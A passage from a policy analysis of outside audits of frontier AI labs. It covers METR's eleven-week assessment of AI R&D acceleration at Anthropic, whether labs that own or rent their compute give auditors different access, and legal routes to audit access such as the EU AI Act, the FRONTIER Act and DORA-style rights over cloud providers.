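The pilot's design makes it harder to compare the labs. A company could leave at any point without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell from xAI's absence whether it refused, withdrew or was never invited. Companies could also remove their own non-public information, and METR mentioned these cuts only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the labs.

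Labs also bring in outsiders to test particular models around release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, summarises what the companies published about these tests in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI used the most outside testers for its GPT-5.5 model, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, the evaluator Apollo Research and the US and British government institutes. Some received versions that refused fewer requests. Google had outsiders test whether Gemini could help with weapons, hacking and the sabotage of AI research. The index lists no outside testers for the dangerous-capability tests on xAI's Grok 4.1.

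The table combines these release tests with evaluators' own accounts of their work.

| Lab | Outside assessors | When | Deepest access described | Training or compute information | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (integrated) | METR; testers of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Around release; METR saw internal models | Internal models with raw reasoning | Pace of progress | Google for its model reports; METR for the pilot, after Google's cuts |
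| Meta (integrated) | METR; other outside evaluators | METR saw internal models | Internal models with raw reasoning | Pace of progress | METR for the pilot, after Meta's cuts |
| xAI (integrated) | METR | No date given | Access to models and free use of them | No detail given | No detail given |
| OpenAI (mostly rents) | METR, Redwood Research, SecureBio, Apollo Research, government institutes | Before release; after the Hugging Face attack | Internal models; transcripts and staff interviews after the attack | Pace of progress; some details of one model's training | OpenAI for its model reports; investigators for theirs, after OpenAI's cuts |
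| Anthropic (mostly rents) | METR, SecureBio, the UK's AI Security Institute | Around release; METR also saw data on unreleased models | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews, then access like an employee's | Training compute and how efficiently Anthropic used it | METR, after Anthropic's cuts; SecureBio needs approval |

xAI's row relies on a general statement in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which names xAI among the companies that have provided access and free use of models.

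Anthropic has given outside auditors the deepest access on record and OpenAI the next deepest, which is consistent with the view that integration narrows access. Google somewhat weakens the case for that view, because it owns its data centres but gave METR the same kind of access as the two labs in the pilot that rent theirs. The gap in access between Google and xAI, which also owns its data centres, is larger than any gap the pilot shows between owners and renters.

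The timing of outside tests matters as much as their depth. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed when outside tests took place relative to its internal use of a model. OpenAI said the testers finished after a period of broad internal use. Even when outsiders test a model before its public release, therefore, thousands of employees may already be using it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

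METR's study of Anthropic, which rents most of its chips, is the most thorough published assessment of a lab's research. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it received (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Anthropic supplied:

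- test scores for models it had not released, with sample tasks
- past gains in the efficiency of its training methods
- measures of training compute, and of how well it used its chips
- staff numbers, and which people it credited with which advances
- internal surveys, counts of code changes and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some sensitive topics

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers, who METR believed knew the most about the subject at the company, met frequently with the assessors and did analysis for them.

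METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Since October 2025, scores on a combined set of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed, and their view of what might slow progress changed several times as they received more detailed data.

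Staff opinion alone would have been a poor guide to how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and this estimate is far above the doubling that the test scores suggest.

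#### Two versions of one report

Part of the work was to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August 2026 public report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

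The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to 2. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have made this comparison.

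#### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

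METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It acknowledged that readers couldn't weigh the evidence themselves and had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and worsen the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, because a description of how to speed up AI research would help anyone trying to do it. But it is a better reason for removing methods than for removing totals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was of each kind.

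Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing and also develop competing models, so a rule against helping other developers also keeps information from two companies that together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. A lab that trained on its own machines would also have competitors, but they wouldn't be running its data centres.

The assessment is weaker evidence of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism than it first appears. METR published it on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A finding that models are improving twice as fast is alarming for safety, but investors might welcome it, so the assessment doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a finding that damaged its business.

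### What METR learned about compute

Compute was central to METR's reasoning. A lab's models might improve faster because its training compute had started growing faster, in which case AI would deserve less of the credit. In a hypothetical example, if a lab tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, compute would help explain why its models kept improving, but not why they began improving twice as fast. If the lab had instead started multiplying its compute by nine each year after that date, compute might explain the whole change.

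METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would halt progress in the next 12 months.

The data behind these conclusions came from Anthropic. METR's published summary of the evidence mentions no invoices, telemetry or confirmations from Amazon, Google or any other supplier, although Anthropic removed the more detailed list. If Anthropic's figures had understated the growth in its training compute, METR could have mistaken the effect of extra chips for the effect of AI. Suppliers' bills would have provided a partial check by showing whether total chip-hours had jumped.

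According to The Indian Express, the assessment also identified three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. The public couldn't have seen this training, and METR knew about the models because Anthropic had told it. To rule out other models that Anthropic hadn't mentioned, METR would have needed to account for all the company's chips, and nothing in its published summary suggests that it tried.

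No one reports that METR needed a supplier's consent for any of this. Renting compute doesn't seem to have hindered METR's access, because the lab already had its own compute figures. A cloud provider's permission would have mattered only if METR had wanted to check those figures.

### What the indices measure

Two indices give scores that are easier to compare than assessments of different kinds. For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, sorts them under 37 indicators in six areas, and sends them to seven independent experts. The experts grade each company from A to F in the areas they know best and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them within each area and then across areas.

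The summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June. The risk assessment column covers a lab's own tests as well as outside testing and review.

| Lab | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D |

The two labs that mostly rent their compute have the highest overall scores, but Google has the same grade as both of them on risk assessment. The grades are also a poor measure of audit access. Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern outsiders, one of which covers rewards for people who report flaws, and none of the 37 indicators overall concerns compute.

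The experts' judgements on outside review are hard to reconcile. One wrote that Anthropic had no independent audit and a "minimal external footprint", although METR had by then reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times and the same edition credits Anthropic's safety policy with providing for outside review. The institute also warns that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a lab that misled the public skilfully could score well.

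The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University began in 2023, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of disclosure. In its original form, these included the amount of compute used to build a model and who owned the hardware. The index counts only what companies publish, so a lab would gain a point for publishing an unchecked compute figure, while Anthropic would gain nothing for showing METR its training compute in confidence.

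### What five labs can show

The three integrated labs average 1.33 on the AI Safety Index, and the two that mostly rent their computing power average 2.47. This gap of 1.14 is smaller than the 1.36 gap between Google and xAI, which are both integrated.

With only five labs, even a perfect division between the two renters and the other three would be weak evidence. There are ten ways to pick two labs out of five, so if ownership had no effect, the two renters would take the top two places one time in ten. The index's other companies don't support the pattern either. Alibaba Cloud, a cloud provider that builds its own models, scored 0.87, and the Chinese lab Z.ai, which isn't part of a cloud provider, scored 0.88. Mistral, a French lab that no cloud provider owns, came last with 0.33.

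Several other differences between the five labs run along nearly the same line as ownership:

- **Stock-market listing.** Google and Meta have had public shareholders for many years, and SpaceX published its prospectus in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private until Anthropic's shares began trading in November. If listed companies are simply more secretive, the ranking would look much the same.
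- **Size and origin.** The integrated labs belong to large companies with many other businesses. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and people who left it over its direction founded Anthropic with safety as a declared purpose.
- **Legal exposure.** A company facing lawsuits has reason to keep outsiders away from its records. Google and OpenAI both face claims that chatbots contributed to deaths, so this factor doesn't divide the labs by ownership, but it may affect how much either will show.

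The comparison partly reflects METR's relationships with the labs, because METR supplies much of the detailed evidence on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but very little on xAI. The contracts are also hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues note that labs usually negotiate access case by case, on terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

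### When a lab's ties changed

Following one lab over time avoids some of these problems, because its culture and history stay roughly the same while its ownership changes. This comparison is possible for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

xAI looks at first like evidence that integration narrows access. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, it fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. It also left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time, and that survey includes questions about outside testing. SpaceX had taken it over in February 2026, between the two editions.

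However, the merger is a doubtful explanation for the decline. The summer edition assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, whose model report dates from November 2025, three months before the merger. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to a subject area in which xAI failed. And xAI already ran its own data centre in Memphis before SpaceX bought it, so the merger did not move the lab from rented chips to owned ones. The unanswered survey is the only part of the decline that clearly came after the merger. It may reflect the new owner's caution, particularly as SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, but a survey is very different from an audit.

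OpenAI, by contrast, loosened its ties to Microsoft through its October 2025 restructuring and later contracts, and outside access deepened over the same period. METR had already evaluated several OpenAI models in partnership with the company, including GPT-4.5 in February 2025. After the restructuring, OpenAI took part in the 2026 pilot and then let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack.

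But access also deepened at labs whose ties did not weaken. Anthropic's links to Amazon and Google grew closer over the same period, and Google and Meta still owned their data centres. All three joined the pilot alongside OpenAI, and METR says the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations had. If access rose by a similar amount whether ties loosened, tightened or stayed the same, the cause is more likely something common to all the labs. Plausible candidates include more capable models, public alarm after the summer's hacking incidents and METR's improved procedure.

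Anthropic has the longest record of outside review. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a company report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted text of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. The eleven-week assessment followed in the autumn. Over a year, METR moved from checking Anthropic's arguments to examining the data behind them, and the redactions grew as the data became more valuable to competitors.

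Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has company computers and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require narrowly defined cuts, which METR may dispute in public. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week assessment, in which Anthropic could remove anything non-public.

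CNA's list of exclusions doesn't include compute, although Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. METR's team may therefore be able to examine how Anthropic divides its chips between projects, even if the figures are never published.

Whether a lab is integrated with a cloud provider explains little of the differences in access. The question under study seems to matter more. METR saw training compute at Anthropic because it couldn't measure the acceleration without it. At both integrated labs and labs that rent compute, no assessor in these published accounts describes checking the lab's compute figures against a separate supplier's records. OpenAI and Anthropic have such suppliers, but outsiders don't appear to have used them.

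Some of those suppliers would not be fully independent in any case. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no shares in it and not depend on it financially, but Amazon and Google both own shares in it.

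## Rights of access in law and contract

METR saw Anthropic's training-compute figures because Anthropic agreed to show them, but it had no right to ask Amazon or Google whether the figures were correct. On a third view of integration, access depends on enforceable rights like this one, and ownership matters only where no such right exists.

An auditor can see a non-public record only if the holder agrees or has a legal duty to hand it over. An integrated firm has reason to refuse because it has its own secrets to protect, and a separate cloud provider has reason to refuse because it owes its customer confidentiality. A legal duty backed by penalties overrides both reasons, so once auditors have a right to the records, it shouldn't matter who owns the data centre.

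The published audits support the point about consent, but the conclusion goes too far. A legal duty that falls only on the lab covers everything inside an integrated firm but does not extend to a data centre that the lab rents. A duty also cannot make a record independent, because Google, if ordered to produce records, would still be giving its own account of its own lab.

Contracts can also create rights of access, as METR's agreements with labs do. But a lab can decline to sign another agreement, and there is no indication that its cloud providers are parties to any of the existing ones.

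### Whom the rules reach

Most rules in force or under discussion place their duties on labs.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Compute information covered | Who may see it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lab | Operations, time and energy used in training | Officials and experts they appoint | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Labs that sign | No more than the Act | Officials; outside evaluators see models only | In use, voluntary |
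| California's SB 53 | Lab | None, apart from its 10²⁶ threshold | Officials receive risk and incident reports | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lab | None, apart from its threshold | Officials receive incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Lab | Any record "reasonably necessary" | Private auditors and licensed verifiers; officials | In committee, under revision |
| US testing framework of June 2026 | Labs that volunteer | None | Government testers see models | In use |
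| US order of 2023 | Lab and owner of a large cluster | Training runs; location and capacity of clusters | Officials | Revoked January 2025 |
| US customer-identification rule | Cloud provider | Foreign customers' identity; some of their training runs | Officials | Proposed January 2024, apparently never final |
| Data Center Act | Data-centre operator | Electricity use | Everyone | Introduced July 2026 |

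The strongest powers now in force are European. The EU AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as the company that puts it on the market, which here means the lab and not the cloud company. The lab must document how many computing operations it used in training and give the document to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A lab that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

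Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft also let the Commission request access to hosting infrastructure, which a compute audit would need most. But the request would go to the lab, and a lab that rents its infrastructure can't grant access to data centres it doesn't run. The Commission could therefore get more access at Google than at Anthropic, unless Anthropic's hosts agreed to help.

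Some of the experts may come from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission says panel members should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That wording excludes people tied to Amazon or Google, which both make models, but it doesn't clearly exclude someone with a stake in a specialist cloud that only rents out chips.

The Act gives no right of access to private auditors whom the Commission hasn't appointed. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes a little further by committing signatories with the most capable models to have qualified outside evaluators test them. The commitment doesn't apply if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if no suitable evaluator can be found. The lab chooses the evaluator, and the commitment covers the models but not the records of how the lab trained them. When the Code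 appeared in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

American state laws rely more on publication. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises three of them. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

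SB 53's duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, did not trigger it. The duty would be even less help to an auditor looking for a hidden training run, because a secret run that hurts nobody isn't an incident.

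The federal government has no general power to make labs submit to testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites labs to hand over models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Labs may find this hard to decline. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as the start of a de facto licensing system. But pressure on labs to show officials finished models does not give private auditors any access or give officials compute records.

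### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes closest of any bill to giving private auditors an enforceable right of access. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts reinforcement learning towards the total, so a lab couldn't stay under the threshold by leaving out rollouts.

The duties increase with the developer's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. In the Washington Examiner's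 *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter at Fathom, which developed the idea, compares it to a crash test and argues that transparency laws leave labs "grading their own homework".

Both kinds of assessor could demand access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and a developer that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't mention compute records, and an auditor who only compares a lab's conduct with its framework might struggle to show a need for chip-hour records. A verification organisation would have a better case, because it must also assess risks from models that a lab uses only internally, and it can't do that without knowing which models exist.

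Ownership of the machines would still affect what these assessors received. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so it owns the telemetry and could hand it over. Anthropic would have to produce its job logs and invoices, but Amazon's telemetry belongs to Amazon, and the bill places no duty on Amazon as Anthropic's host. At SpaceX, access might depend on company structure. The bill counts affiliated companies' revenue and spending when measuring a developer's size, but requires only the developer to grant access. If one subsidiary trained Grok and another held the data centres, the auditor might have to argue over whose records the bill covers.

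The FRONTIER Act would thus widen access most at integrated firms, apparently unintentionally. It would still help somewhat where a provider refuses access, because the verification organisation must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Officials would learn that Amazon had refused, even if they couldn't reverse the decision.

Its rules on conflicts of interest also don't cover cloud providers. A developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, but nothing similar applies to the companies whose records the auditor relies on. The ownership disclosure rules are looser for listed developers, which would have to name only shareholders with at least 50%, while private developers would have to name everyone with 5% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to list Microsoft, but Anthropic, now that it is publicly listed, would not have to list Amazon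 or Google, although its prospectus already names them.

The bill has made little formal progress. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, set out revisions that would expand independent verification and let stricter state laws stand. Ten days later, she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

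### Rules for whoever owns the machines

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. The requirement covered Amazon's clusters as well as those owned by AI labs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

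The reporting threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. With chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 100,000 chips in one data centre, or half as many if the owner counts 8-bit operations. The 40,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have been below the threshold, though a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a separate report from the lab. The cluster report covered only capacity, so it would have given officials the upper limit for a compute account but no information about how the owner used the cluster.

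The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was aimed at foreign hackers and would not have covered Anthropic's or OpenAI's own training.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required cluster operators to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and keep the records for the state's attorney general. It would also have required developers to undergo annual outside audits. With both requirements, officials could have compared a lab's audited claims with the cluster operator's records. The bill's successor, SB 53, includes neither requirement.

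Of the proposals now before Congress, Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Act (S.5054) does the most to regulate the owners of the machines. According to King & Spalding, any site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whoever owns it, would have to report its water and electricity use each year for publication and disclose whether it generates its own power. The disclosure about power generation would help with sites like xAI's first Memphis data centre.

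Annual energy totals are too coarse to identify a training run. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 40,000 chips running for 90 days use about 121,000 megawatt-hours. That is about a tenth of the 1.2 million megawatt-hours a 140-megawatt site uses in a year at full capacity, and the total would not distinguish the run from other work. The bill's provision on confidentiality clauses is more useful to auditors. It would void clauses that prevent the required disclosures, including those in contracts with landlords and utilities. A compute-audit law could do the same to confidentiality clauses between labs and their cloud providers.

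### What banks can demand from a cloud provider

European banks already have the kind of access right that AI auditors lack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives them this right because regulators feared that a failure at one cloud company could stop many banks at once.

The lower level is contractual. A bank remains fully responsible for work it outsources, and it must keep a register of all its technology contracts. If a contract supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the contract must give the bank, an auditor the bank appoints, and the bank's regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The provider must cooperate with inspections on its premises, and no other clause may limit these rights. If an inspection would affect other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.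 A small bank would have little chance of negotiating such terms with Amazon, but it does not have to, because no bank may sign such a contract without them.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate the technology providers on which the financial system most depends, and one of the three becomes the lead overseer of each provider. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. A provider that obstructs it can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The overseer can't force a provider to follow its recommendations, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

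The three largest cloud providers are therefore already subject to outside inspection, which undercuts any claim that their data centres are too sensitive to open to outsiders. DORA would still need several changes before it could support audits of AI training.

The most important difference between a bank's audit of its cloud provider and an AI audit is who should hold the right of access. A bank wants to know whether its cloud is safe, so it has good reason to use its audit rights. An AI auditor would examine the provider's records to check the provider's customer, the lab. The lab might prefer that nobody used the right, so the law would have to give it to the auditor directly and prevent the lab from waiving it.

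The law would also have to specify which records the provider must keep or disclose. DORA's inspections concern security and continuity of service. A clause for AI might require the provider to tell the auditor how many chips of each type the lab used each month, and to keep detailed telemetry for two years after a large run ends.

Integrated firms need separate treatment. DORA's contract rules apply even when a bank buys technology from another company in its own group, an approach that would also suit Google Cloud and Google DeepMind. But DORA exempts providers that serve only their own group from designation as critical. Copying that exemption unchanged would spare a lab's in-house data centres from direct inspection, even though there would be no outside supplier's records to check instead.

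Finally, a new law would have to cover existing contracts. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs to 2036, so a right that applied only to new agreements would miss most of the compute the lab will use for the next decade. After DORA entered into force, financial firms had two years to bring their contracts into line before it applied.

### Remedies for tied firms

An auditor with a right of access can obtain records, but those records may come from a cloud provider with a stake in the lab. Five remedies could reduce this problem, and they suit different kinds of ties between the provider and the lab.

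The cheapest option is added reporting. A lab and a provider that owns part of it could each send the regulator monthly chip-hour totals, along with a record of any discounts, early renewals or share sales between them, since a lab could use these to pay for the provider's silence. For an integrated firm, two reports from the same management would add little, so the second should come from the electricity company.

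Separate accounts would help auditors of integrated firms. EU telecoms law lets national regulators order a dominant company that both owns a network and sells services over it to keep separate accounts and show what it charges itself. A similar rule could require Google Cloud to bill Google DeepMind for chip-hours. Auditors would then have invoices at published prices to compare with other customers' bills. A false entry would still cost Google nothing unless an outsider tested the usage meter, so the accounts would need a supporting report from a service auditor.

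Whistleblowers can reveal what no log contains. For example, a cloud provider's engineers might report that they saw a partner lab cut short its safety tests. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, but it doesn't cover engineers at cloud companies that aren't themselves developers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft that, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers, but none of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the Act does so. Protecting provider staff and contractors would cost little and is the remedy most directly aimed at collusion, because two companies can collude in secret only if their employees stay silent.

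Licensing cloud providers would let a regulator set conditions, such as keeping telemetry and answering auditors truthfully, and punish breaches. But no regulator could credibly threaten to revoke Amazon's licence, because a large part of the economy depends on its cloud. Licensing would therefore work only with smaller penalties that officials would actually use.

The most drastic remedy is to limit the ties between labs and cloud providers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Broadband Breakfast reports that the framework would also ban cross-shareholdings, shared directors and exclusive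 bundles, but doesn't define "AI company" (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Jayapal confirmed in December that Amazon would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena (*Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026).

If applied strictly, the plan would separate Gemini from Google's data centres, Grok from Colossus, and Amazon from its Anthropic shares. Each lab's records would then be kept by an outside company that owns no shares in the lab. That would restore the independence that integration removes, but auditors would see no more than they do now unless the charter also gave them a right to the records. A separate cloud provider could also remain dependent on one big customer, as SpaceX depends on Anthropic. DORA-style rights would give auditors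 access to records at every lab without a breakup, and they should come first.

### Why competition reviews passed over audit access

Competition authorities have looked at these partnerships more closely than any other regulator, but audit access played no part in their decisions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several. In a merger review, the CMA must first establish that two businesses have come under common ownership or control, which can include "material influence", and that the deal is large enough to qualify. It considers whether the deal would substantially lessen competition only if both conditions are met.

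Three of the cases ended before that last step. In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the size thresholds. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review. Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up Inflection's staff did count as a merger, but the CMA cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. None of these tests depended on the provider's independence as a witness.

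Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competition enforcement is necessary but can't by itself supply transparency or an effective way to challenge a dominant firm's decisions. Competition remedies can even work against auditors. An authority that feared a provider was learning a lab's secrets might order a firewall between their staff. The engineers who could have told an auditor what happened during a run would then know much less, though the billing records would remain.

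Merger conditions could in principle include audit access. Authorities often require merging firms to pay for a monitoring trustee, an independent person who inspects their records and reports to the authority. This is close to what a compute audit needs. But a condition normally has to remedy a loss of competition. British ministers can also intervene in mergers on a few other grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability, and could add AI safety to these grounds with Parliament's approval. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 offers a more direct route, because it covers AI companies, applies to both British and foreign buyers, and lets the government impose conditions on deals.

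The more serious weakness is that conditions bind only firms that are doing a deal, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. An authority could have attached conditions when SpaceX took over xAI, and could do so if Amazon sought votes in Anthropic, but those conditions would not affect Google or Meta. A general law would still be needed, though conditions would be a useful addition to it.

### Objections to a right of access

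Critics object first to the cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, and Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA argued in December that conflicting state rules burden small firms most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a good argument for one national standard but a poor one against auditing frontier labs, because the verification duty in the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of development spending over three years. An audit costing $5 million a year would add 0.15% to that spending.

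Leaks are a more serious worry, particularly for telemetry that might reveal how a lab trains its models. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to work on site and bar them from copying documents, and it would exempt verification reports from freedom-of-information requests. A compute confirmation needs less protection than most audit evidence because it contains no code or data. It still has commercial value to rivals, so the compute figure should go only to the auditor and the regulator, and the public should learn only whether it matched the lab's account.

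Officials may also fail to use their powers well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, has an annual appropriation of $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic's original rent to SpaceX came to about that much every nine hours. The June draft proposed $100 million. An agency so much poorer than the firms it oversees will depend on them for expertise, and its staff may hope to work for them. Licensed private verifiers would bring in more skill, but the lab would choose and pay its verifier, as the factories did in Gujarat. The bill's main safeguard against this is that a verifier can lose its licence if models it has passed turn out to be unsafe.

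Conversely, an official could use access to harm a lab, a reasonable fear given the sudden export-control order against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would guard against this with deadlines and appeals. An emergency order restricting a model would expire after 45 days, or 90 if final, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing.

Labs could also move abroad, but that makes it hard to escape a rule that applies wherever the product is sold. The EU AI Act covers any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the lab trained it. Duties on data centres are easier to avoid, because a lab could train at a foreign site whose owner has no obligation to answer an auditor. DORA addresses the same problem by restricting which providers customers may use. Once the authorities designate a foreign provider as critical, banks may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within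 a year. An AI law could similarly let labs sell a model only if every company that supplied compute for its training had agreed to answer auditors' requests. This would cover data centres in any country, provided the auditor could find out that the lab had used them.
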